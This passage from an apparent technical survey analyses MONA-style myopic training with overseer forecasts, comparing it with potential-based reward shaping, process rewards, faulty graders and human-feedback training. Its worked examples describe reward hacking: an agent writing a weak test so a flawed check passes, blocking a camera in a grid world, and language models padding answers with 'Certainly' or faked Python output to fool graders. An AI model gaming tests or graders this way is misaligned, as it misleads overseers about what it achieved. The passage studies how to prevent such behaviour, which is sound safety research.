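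Their recipe for a prover of middling strength is best-of-$K$: let the agent try $K$ times from the same point and count a success if any attempt is right. If the agent alone succeeds with probability $Q_\pi$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q_\pi)^K$. Applied to the present agent in the repair task, this gives:

| First step | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 0.40 | 0.87 | above 0.999 |
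| Patch at once | 0.45 | 0.91 | above 0.999 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.999 |

The gap between patching and rewriting grows from 0.25 to 0.32 with four attempts and almost disappears with 32. But the order of the steps never changes, because a higher $Q_\pi$ always gives a higher best-of-$K$ value. Best-of-$K$ can therefore make the agent's existing preferences clearer, but the prover has to be a different policy to show that reproducing the fault would be better if a more capable policy took over.

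Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one small update improves the agent. With $\eta$ for the size of the update and constant factors left out, it is

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_\mu(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_\mu(s,a)\,A_\pi(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

The variance is large when the prover's advantages differ a lot between the steps the agent tries. The other term is large when the prover and the agent agree about which steps are good, and negative when they disagree. If the agent in the repair task tries the three openings equally often, the bracket comes to 0.040 with the overseer as prover, 0.035 with best-of-4, 0.023 with the agent itself and 0.011 with the flawless agent. The flawless agent's advantages differ between steps almost as much as the overseer's, but they favor the rewrite, which the present agent can't finish.

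The experiments used Gemma 2, a family of Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the first set, the models were not trained further, and a search program built solutions step by step, keeping the partial solutions with the best effective reward. This was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking one with a model that scores only the result. Best-of-4 was the best prover for the smallest model, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32. When the researchers used the three models as provers for one another, the 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than when it served as its own prover.

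They then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. With the bonus, the final models were more than 7% more accurate than models trained on outcomes alone, and the smallest model reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both agents, even though each agent overtook it within a few updates. This fits the bound quite well, since a weak prover can still tell steps apart. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

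Choudhury tried a similar mixture for language agents. The scorer learned $(1-\alpha)\,Q_\pi + \alpha\,A_\mu$, where $\mu$ was a reference policy that completed 65.0% of the ALFWorld tasks. With $\alpha = 0.5$, training was stable and the agent reached 82.0%. Without the reference policy, an agent that started by imitating $\mu$ fell from 64% to 32% during training before recovering. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of continuation, because the reference policy's values came from 70,000 episodes and the agent's own from only 10,000. *AgentPRM* (2025) measures progress without a separate prover. Its scorer learns from the acting agent's own episodes and is trained to match both the value of each step and the change in value from the previous step.

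Setlur and colleagues' bonus is myopic, as in MONA, because each step's bonus adjusts only that step. But they also train on an outcome reward, which is credited to every earlier step, so multi-step reward hacks remain possible.

The outcome reward also corrects for a badly chosen prover. If the flawless agent's advantages encourage the present agent to rewrite and its repairs then fail, the outcome reward discourages further rewriting. Setlur and colleagues' prover can therefore speed up learning even if it would be a poor guide on its own. A MONA agent has no such correction, so its continuation policy has to rank the steps well.

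## How foresight rewards differ from potential-based reward shaping

Farquhar and colleagues call the overseer's approval a kind of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to a task to guide the agent. The best-known kind, potential-based shaping, closely resembles MONA because both add a guess about the future to the reward for each step. But in potential-based shaping the agent still learns from all later rewards, which almost reverses the guess's effect.

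A potential, written $\Phi$, is a score for each situation. It can be any number, including an overseer's forecast of success. The agent gets an extra reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the repair task without discounting, suppose the overseer gives the broken program a 0.60 chance of eventually being repaired. The forecast rises to 0.70 if the agent first reproduces the fault, but falls to 0.50 if it patches immediately and to 0.30 if it rewrites the module. The reward is the change in the forecast, so these actions receive +0.10, −0.10 and −0.30.

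### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential of the final situation is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent can't influence.

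The table shows four plans carried out to the end. The expected final reward assumes that the agent has learned to carry out each plan well. The last plan is a multi-step reward hack in which the agent gets the full reward for passing its own weak test, because the environment's check is flawed.

| Plan | Forecast after each step | Shaping rewards | Their sum | Expected final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
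| Reproduce the fault, trace and fix it, hand in | 0.70, 0.80, 0 | +0.10, +0.10, −0.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Patch at once, hand in | 0.50, 0 | −0.10, −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Rewrite the module, check old invoices, hand in | 0.30, 0.90, 0 | −0.30, +0.60, −0.90 | −0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Write a weak test, submit a patch that passes it | 0.20, 0 | −0.40, −0.20 | −0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Shaping lowers every total by 0.60, so their order doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*: adding $F$ to the reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

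The potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including where the training program cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, shaping can change which ending the agent prefers. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the last step earns $100 + 10\gamma$ for the first ending and $1000\gamma$ for the second, so the agent prefers the second whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. Cancelling the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve this, because the same gap in potential can occur one step earlier.

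### The same numbers under myopic optimisation

Under myopic optimisation, later shaping rewards don't count towards the first step, so they can't cancel the shaping reward given there. The agent compares shaping rewards of +0.10, −0.10, −0.30 and −0.40 and reproduces the fault. MONA's approval doesn't subtract $\Phi(s)$, but $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a given situation, so approvals of 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 lead to the same choice.

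An ordinary agent trained with these shaping rewards ends up writing the weak test because that plan has the highest total reward. The overseer's low forecast lowers the plan's reward by 0.40 on the first step, but the other plans lose just as much by the end. Shaping therefore can't remove a flaw in the environment's reward. The myopic agent avoids the hack because its training never credits the final reward to the step that sets up the hack.

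The myopic agent also inherits the overseer's errors. It misses the best honest plan, the rewrite, because the overseer rates it at only 0.30. If the environment's check were sound, an ordinary agent could still discover that plan, since checking the old invoices earns back +0.60 on the next step. A wrong potential may delay the discovery, perhaps for a long time, but it doesn't change which plan is best.

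Using MONA's approvals as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning would be a mistake, because an agent that has traced the fault could rerun its test forever and collect 0.80 each time. Generous human trainers can create similar loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the problem in a small grid world by rewarding the agent for every move towards the goal without penalizing moves away. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs, and the trained agents looped in almost every test episode.

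### A starting guess that experience corrects

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, explains why a bad potential does no permanent damage. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of each action value. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next situation. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its estimates. Both make the same correction after the same step:

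$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

The left side is the correction with shaping, and the right side is the correction with the higher starting estimates. The two agents' estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a situation, so the agents choose actions the same way under almost any common selection rule. In effect, a potential is a first guess that the agent corrects with experience, whereas MONA's forecast remains the training target whatever the agent experiences.

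Starting guesses can still greatly affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the number of situations and actions to find a goal. In environments without randomness, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time.

Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. If $\Phi$ is the optimal value, the best action in each situation has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one. An agent whose estimates all start at zero will try the best action, find it is worth zero, and have no reason to prefer it to actions it hasn't tried. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that slightly pessimistic starting estimates solve this, because the best action then stands out as soon as the agent tries it. *Automatic Reward Shaping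 from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites similar results for agents that usually take the best-rated action and occasionally a random one. How fast they learn depends on how optimistic their starting estimates are compared with the potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied how quickly a neural network agent learns, using 160 training runs. The agent sees only a small area around itself and must find the one opening in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. With the wider of two fields of view, average success over training was 0.56 without shaping and 0.84 when the potential measured the shortest path around the lava. When the potential measured straight-line distance, average success was 0.45, which was not reliably different from the result without shaping.

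Shaping also made early training more dangerous. Over the first 500,000 steps, the agent died in the lava in 22.5% of episodes without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. Both potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the theorem requires them to be 0 in the lava too. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earns about +0.50, while the best step forward earns at most about +0.12. The shaping rewards even out over a whole episode and dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training encounters the large immediate reward first.

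A myopic agent trained on these shaping rewards would learn to step into the lava. A potential that works for shaping therefore may not work as a foresight reward. Negative distance to the goal is a reasonable potential, but it isn't a forecast of reward, because expected future reward is zero for a dead agent and should be positive for a living one.

On an easier task with a narrower view, all 10 runs without shaping succeeded, but 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the agent was collecting small shaping rewards while it waited. They shifted the potential to penalize waiting, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the researchers did not establish why.

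### A dial between the two methods

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, combine a forecast with real outcomes in adjustable proportions. With $h$ for the forecast and $\lambda$ for a number between 0 and 1, they train the agent on a new reward and a smaller discount factor:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[h(s')\mid s,a] \qquad\qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

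At $\lambda = 1$ the forecast disappears and the agent faces the original task. At $\lambda = 0$ it counts only the immediate reward plus the forecast, which is the MONA objective. With the forecasts and final rewards from the table, the values of the first steps are:

$$\text{reproduce: } 0.70 + 0.10\lambda \qquad \text{patch: } 0.50 \qquad \text{rewrite: } 0.30 + 0.60\lambda \qquad \text{weak test: } 0.20 + 0.80\lambda$$

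The agent reproduces the fault until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.71 and writes the weak test after that. It never rewrites, because the hack overtakes the good plan first. A middle value of $\lambda$ can help with other errors. If the overseer rated reproducing the fault at only 0.45, the value of that action would be $0.45 + 0.35\lambda$. The agent would then patch when $\lambda$ is below about 0.14, reproduce the fault when it is between 0.14 and 0.56, and hack when it is higher. Finding a safe value would require knowing roughly how wrong the forecasts are and how tempting the hacks are.

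Cheng and colleagues had a different purpose. They wanted faster learning on rewards they trusted, so they raise $\lambda$ during training until the forecast no longer counts. Any flaw in the environment's reward then has its full effect again. They prove that if the forecast is within $\epsilon$ of the optimal value everywhere, after adding whatever constant fits best, relying on it costs at most

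$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is $10{,}000\,\epsilon$ at $\lambda = 0$ and about $35\,\epsilon$ at $\lambda = 0.95$. These are worst cases, and a forecast with large errors can still be useful if it ranks situations well. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a row of ten cells. The values of a random policy guide it better than those of a short-sighted policy because they rise and fall in the same places as the optimal values, even though the random policy earns less from the start.

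On five simulated robot tasks, Cheng and colleagues' method generally learned faster than the same algorithm without forecasts, though one task improved only slightly. Potential-based shaping with the same forecasts did worse than no shaping. They say this is because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which their learning algorithm is very sensitive, and because it gives the algorithm no signal that it can safely look less far ahead. However, they tuned the schedule for $\lambda$ separately on each task, which probably helped their own method.

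Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) also use potentials in *PGPO*, but they state that their method doesn't preserve the optimal policy as shaping does. A language agent attempts the same household task several times, and the potential of a situation is the average return of the attempts that passed through it. Each change in potential adjusts the credit for only the step that caused it, much as in Setlur and colleagues' process advantage verifiers, so opening the right cabinet can earn credit even in an attempt that later fails. Because the potentials come from realised outcomes, the method doesn't offer MONA's protection either.

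### Potentials from language and vision models

Potential-based shaping can use cheap, unreliable judges because no choice of potential changes the best policy. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose asking a language model how far the agent has progressed and using the answer as the potential. They checked the theorem on a task with three situations, using potentials up to 20 times as large as the real reward, and the best policy stayed the same every time. They don't claim that the method speeds up learning.

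Müller and Kudenko (2026) measured learning speed in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A small model that reads images and text compares two pictures of a simulated robot and picks the one closer to the goal. A second model learns a potential from these choices. Depending on the task, 48% to 75% of the choices were correct, compared with 49.5% for always naming the same picture. Shaping still sped up learning on all five main tasks, and it helped a little on two others where the choices were no better than chance.

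When the researchers added the learned scores directly to the reward instead, learning improved about as much on two of the five tasks and suffered on the other three. Both versions used ordinary reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows the value of cancellation but doesn't test MONA.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the image model with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set. When the judge got every answer wrong, the agent learned slowly at first but still mastered the real task, and eventually did better than without shaping. They suggest that even bad guidance may have made the agent explore more. A myopic agent trained with the same judge would learn to move away from the goal.

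Their potential changes as new comparisons arrive, whereas the original theorem assumes a fixed one, so they rely on a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko that covers changing potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees still hold in modern training programs, which often reuse old experience and rescale rewards.

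Some developers do without the guarantee and let a language model write the extra rewards as program code. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026). In one task, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Its success rate rose from 2.3% without extra rewards to 97.6% after the language model had revised its code based on short trial runs. In a simpler task with lava, the first version of the code lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. Wang and colleagues found two common faults: the code misread the environment's data, or it gave so much reward along the way that the agent had little need to finish.

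## How accurate the forecasts must be

A MONA agent never receives a later reward that could correct a bad forecast, so the forecasts have to be good enough by themselves. The simplest guarantee assumes that all of them are close to the truth. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the score for an action, meaning its instantaneous reward plus the overseer's forecast. Suppose every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true action value $Q_\mu(s,a)$, where $\mu$ is the continuation policy. The agent takes the action with the highest score, $\pi(s)$, while $a^*$ is the action with the highest true value. Then

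$$Q_\mu(s,\pi(s)) \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,\pi(s)) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,a^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q_\mu(s,a^*) - 2\varepsilon \;\ge\; V_\mu(s) - 2\varepsilon$$

The error counts twice because the overseer may overrate the chosen action by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by $\varepsilon$. The same loss can occur at every later step, so the proof that MONA improves on $\mu$ now gives a weaker result:

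$$V_\pi(s) \;\ge\; V_\mu(s) - 2\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) \;=\; V_\mu(s) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the agent can fall short of $\mu$ by up to $2\varepsilon T$ in a task of $T$ steps. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a bound of the same form for estimates of the best achievable values. They also warn that a policy with only a small loss of reward may never reach its goal if distant rewards count for very little.

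The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 2, which is more than the whole reward if success is worth 1. Calculating $\varepsilon$ also requires knowing the true values. Singh and Yee describe a partial solution, which is to compare each value estimate with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-step estimate that any action offers. If the two never differ by more than $\delta$, the estimates are within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a difference of 0.01 still allows an error of 1.

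### Ranking matters more than level

Agents usually do much better than this worst case. In the earlier example, the overseer succeeds 60% of the time. The first choice is between reproducing the fault (0.70) and patching at once (0.50), and the second is between tracing the cause (0.80) and guessing at a fix (0.60). With errors of up to 0.05, the bound for two choices guarantees a success rate of only 0.40. But errors that small can't reverse a gap of 0.20, so the agent makes both choices correctly and succeeds with probability 0.80. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that an error of at most $\Lambda$ can change the top-rated action only where the gap between the best two actions is at most $2\Lambda$.

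An error does no harm if it is the same for every action in a situation, because training compares each score with the average. An overseer who rates all three openings 0.25 too high still trains the agent to start by reproducing the fault.

Shrinking every forecast by the same factor is riskier if some of the reward arrives immediately. In the earlier example, patching earns 0.2 immediately and 0.4 later, while reproducing the fault earns nothing immediately and 0.9 later. If the overseer reports only 30% of the later reward, patching totals 0.32 and reproducing the fault totals 0.27, so the agent patches even though the forecasts rank the later rewards correctly. The agent makes this choice whenever the overseer reports less than 40% of the later reward.

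A standard identity shows exactly what the agent gains or loses compared with $\mu$:

$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_\mu(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\mu(s_t,\pi(s_t))\Big]$$

The right-hand side adds up the true advantages of the actions the agent takes in the situations it reaches. Reproducing the fault and tracing the cause each have an advantage of 0.10, so together they raise success from 0.60 to 0.80. The forecasts affect this sum only by influencing which actions the agent chooses.

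The identity also gives a rough answer to how accurate an overseer must be. Suppose each situation offers two actions whose values differ by $g$. The overseer's own policy picks the better one with probability $p$, and the overseer's forecasts rank the two correctly with probability $q$. The agent then gains an average of

$$q\,(1-p)\,g - (1-q)\,p\,g = (q-p)\,g$$

per step. If the overseer chooses at random, forecasts that are right 60% of the time already help. If the overseer picks the better action 90% of the time, the forecasts must be right more than 90% of the time, or the agent would do better by imitating the overseer. In real tasks the gaps vary, and a mistake about a large gap costs more than one about a small gap.

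### Noise, fixed errors and bias

Two overseers with equally large errors can train very different agents, depending on whether the errors change from one rating to the next.

Suppose first that each rating contains fresh random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the overseer rates two actions $n$ times each and compares the averages, the chance of ranking them wrongly is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

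where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With a gap of 0.20 and noise of 0.25, a single comparison is wrong about 29% of the time. With averages of 25 ratings, that falls to about 0.2%. Developers don't even have to calculate the averages, because each rating changes the policy only slightly and the noise largely cancels over many episodes. Fresh noise therefore costs mainly training time.

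Now suppose the errors are just as large but never change, perhaps because a trained model always gives the same wrong score to the same step. If the errors are unrelated from one step to another, the agent makes the wrong choice in about 29% of situations with a gap of 0.20, and more training only makes it follow the wrong scores more reliably. The damage depends on the gap:

| Gap between the two actions | Situations with the wrong choice | Average loss per situation |
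|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48% | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 29% | 0.057 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 0.009 |

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains the pattern. As the gap in value between two actions grows, an agent is less likely to confuse them but loses more when it does. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that noise does the most harm when it is about as large as the gap. It adds that when an algorithm builds each estimate from later estimates, an error can spread until even a very bad action looks best. MONA's training doesn't pass estimates back in this way, although an overseer's forecast for an early step may still contain mistakes about later ones.

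Asking more overseers can reduce a fixed error, but only if their mistakes differ. If half the variance of their errors is shared, averaging the forecasts of 25 overseers lowers the rate of wrong choices from 29% to 22%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

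Bias against a whole type of step does the most damage. An overseer who underrates preparation by 0.25 scores reproducing the fault at 0.45 instead of 0.70. Patching scores 0.50, so the agent learns to patch. If the agent happens to reproduce the fault anyway, the same bias lowers the score for tracing the cause from 0.80 to 0.55, below the 0.60 for guessing. A neural network policy may also learn to avoid preparation when working on other programs, since preparation scores badly everywhere. Outcomes never correct this bias, however long the training lasts.

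An overseer that overlooks a quality usually does less harm than one that is biased against it. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming task, the overseer ignored how much the tests covered, so thin and thorough tests got roughly the same score, and MONA's training gave the agent little reason to favour the thin ones.

### Evidence from faulty graders

The best experiments on these differences come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or model marks each of a language model's answers right or wrong. Although these marks aren't forecasts, a wrong mark has a similar effect to a wrong score in MONA, because the whole answer counts as a single action with a single score.

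If a grader wrongly accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of good ones, the average difference in score between good and bad answers is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Random mistakes shrink this gap but don't reverse it until $J$ falls below zero. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped all the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% after training on correct rewards. The grader preferred wrong answers on the flipped questions, but the model learned from the others and generalized. So unrelated fixed errors can partly average out across similar situations. This tolerance varies a lot between models, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards for only 30% of the questions.

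In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small language models on sums with long decimals and deliberately added errors to a perfect grader. Random errors mostly slowed the training. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and improved for a while, but stopped improving well below its normal accuracy. When the grader accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect grader.

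The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each phrase, which Egashira and colleagues measured as the average true advantage of answers containing the phrase. Rewarding a common phrase that usually accompanied good answers led to a plateau, while rewarding a common phrase that accompanied bad answers led to collapse. Rare phrases that accompanied bad answers mostly faded during training. An overseer's bias towards a type of step probably works similarly, doing most harm if the agent already takes such steps often and they are usually bad.

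Rejecting good answers was less damaging as long as the model could find other answers that the grader accepted. When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. But Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects everything in one domain, the model has nothing to learn from in that domain. Similarly, if the overseer underrates tests, a repairing agent could turn to another kind of preparation that the overseer rates fairly, but it has no such alternative if the overseer underrates all preparation.

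They also tried using the perfect grader for some training steps. Using it on every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Occasional, much more careful forecasts might help a biased overseer in the same way, but only if the extra care removes the bias.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows mathematically why more data can't fix systematic errors. In its setting, an agent learns over $K$ episodes from the preferences of $M$ sources, whose total mismatch with the true preferences is at most $\omega$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, any learning method can lose at least

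$$\max\big\{\sqrt{K/M},\ \omega\big\}$$

in the worst case. With 10,000 episodes and 25 sources, the first term is 20, or 0.002 per episode. An average mismatch of 0.05 per episode makes the second term 500. Adding episodes or sources makes the noise less important per episode, but the average loss from the mismatch can stay at 0.05.

### Why a low average error can mislead

Comparing overseers by their average error on a sample of steps can lead a developer to choose the worse one. Suppose one overseer has fresh noise of 0.25 on every rating, and another errs only by underrating preparation by 0.25. If one step in ten is preparation, the average error is 0.20 for the noisy overseer and 0.025 for the biased one. Yet the biased overseer teaches the agent to patch, while the noisy one teaches it to reproduce the fault. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that a grader that accepted wrong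 answers that were slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted only those on one side, even though the second grader made fewer mistakes at the start.

A test sample may also contain too few of the steps that the trained agent will take. Suppose one step in 1,000 is a weak test that checks a single easy invoice, and the overseer overrates it by 0.80. That adds only 0.0008 to the average error. But if the mistake makes weak tests the top-rated option, the trained agent will write them every time, and the error on those steps will be 0.80. In general, an average error of $\bar\varepsilon$ allows an error as large as $\bar\varepsilon/p$ on a kind of step that makes up a fraction $p$ of the sample. Gupta and Joshi cite earlier theory that also shows wrong rewards in just a few situations can cause nearly the worst possible loss.

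Accuracy can also fall as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader's success at rejecting wrong answers dropped from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger, although that study didn't involve reinforcement learning. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. For foresight rewards, the most useful test would be to check whether the overseer ranks the agent's available actions correctly, with extra weight on choices where a mistake would do more harm.

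### Noisy and learned forecasts in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues also tested inaccurate forecasts in Camera Dropbox, the grid world where an agent can block a camera. They added normally distributed noise with a mean of zero to the exact forecasts and used the result as the approval. They don't mention drawing new noise during training, and their training method, value iteration, calculates the best actions from a table of rewards. So the noise seems to have been a fixed error in each situation, which more training could not average out.

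As the noise increased, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the intended task less consistently. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but lengthening the horizon also made hacking more common. Even with large noise, however, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well and never hacked.

The size of the rewards helps explain why noise hurt the most short-sighted agents so much. Delivering a box gives a reward of 1 and each step a penalty of 0.01, so a wasted move usually changes the true value by only 0.01 or 0.02. At one setting the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, at least 45 times as large. A longer horizon lets the agent see the real reward for the box, which is large enough to stand out from the noise.

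Without any forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy forecasts (noise of 0.9). The random errors in those forecasts presumably made some of the moves that lead to hacking look good. In another version, where blocking the camera could take up to three boxes, the hacks were more complicated, so the agent could use longer horizons without hacking. This helps only if a developer has some idea of how complicated the hacks will be.

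These results are encouraging about random errors, but they don't cover bias. An overseer who overrated every move that pushes a box towards the camera could do far more harm than one who made random errors, even with a much smaller average error.

Heath tried forecasts from logistic classifiers, which are simple statistical models, trained on sample episodes. These learned forecasts have more realistic errors. The reward was the predicted chance of the intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking. None of the runs with these learned overseers returned to heavy hacking, but even the best one did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

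The classifiers may have ranked the moves badly, or the agent may have had too little time to learn from a reasonable ranking. An episode can last 50 steps, so the best run's 1,536 training steps may have covered as few as 31 episodes. The agent's average return was −0.363, compared with −0.50 in step penalties for an agent that wanders until time runs out, so it evidently achieved very little. It also had few chances to hack, since it would hardly ever deliver a second box when it rarely delivered the first.

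Most of Heath's settings were run only once, so luck may also have affected the results. Training an agent on exact forecasts for the same 1,536 steps would show how much of the shortfall came from the short training. Training on the classifiers for a million steps would show whether the agent eventually learns the task and whether it also learns to hack.

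## Human feedback as a forecast

People who train an agent with praise and scolding rarely write down a forecast. They press one key for good behaviour and another for bad, usually within a second of the action. A developer who uses these ratings as foresight rewards assumes that the trainer has already thought about where the action leads. If trainers praised only an action's immediate results, an agent that learned from each rating separately would never learn to reproduce a bug before fixing it, because reproducing a bug doesn't fix anything by itself.

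Trainers seem to think ahead. But they also rate the same action higher or lower depending on how the agent has been behaving, which makes it harder to say exactly what they are forecasting.

### How TAMER learns from a trainer

TAMER, which Knox and Stone used to train a Tetris agent, relies on the trainer to judge each action by its long-term effects. But Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a fast agent may act again before the trainer can respond to its last action.

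TAMER therefore divides each rating among recent actions according to how likely it is that the trainer was reacting to each one. In one grid world, the agent moved every 0.8 seconds and the trainer's assumed reaction time was between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds, so a rating that arrived 0.25 seconds into a move counted 40% towards that move and 60% towards the one before.

TAMER fits its model of the trainer, $\hat H(s,a)$, to these shares. The model also covers actions the trainer has never rated, and the agent follows its highest prediction:

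$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \hat H(s,a)$$

This is MONA's rule with a predicted rating in place of $r^I + r^A$, and it amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and Stone reported that their Tetris agent averaged more than 50 cleared lines a game by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents of the time that learned without a trainer.

### Why an agent that adds up praise may never finish

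An agent could instead treat the ratings as ordinary rewards and try to collect as many as possible. This goes wrong because people are generous with praise. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) cite a study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. In Knox and Stone's own records, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment overall, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear 10 lines a game.

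Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards a goal and −0.5 for every step away, and the episode ends at the goal. An agent standing next to the goal can finish and collect 1. Or it can step back and forth forever, which is worth

$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \cdots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.7$ this comes to 0.39, so the agent finishes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it comes to 2.1 and with $\gamma = 0.99$ to 24.6, so the agent never finishes. The trainer could offer a reward at the goal larger than the value of stepping back and forth, but with $\gamma = 1$ no finite reward is large enough. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. A myopic agent compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and −0.5, and walks into the goal.

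In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone tested this on mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a model to each of 19 trainers' ratings, then trained new agents on the models with different discount factors. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. Yet for every model, the agent received more predicted praise per episode at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. However, the trainers had originally taught myopic agents and may have adapted their ratings to such agents.

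So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people trained the agent live. They recruited trainers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly assigned each one an agent with one of five discount factors. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 cells by a route of at least 19 moves. Training stopped after it had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves. The published group sizes and significance tests imply the following numbers of full successes:

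| Discount factor | Trainers whose agent reached the goal all five times |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 |
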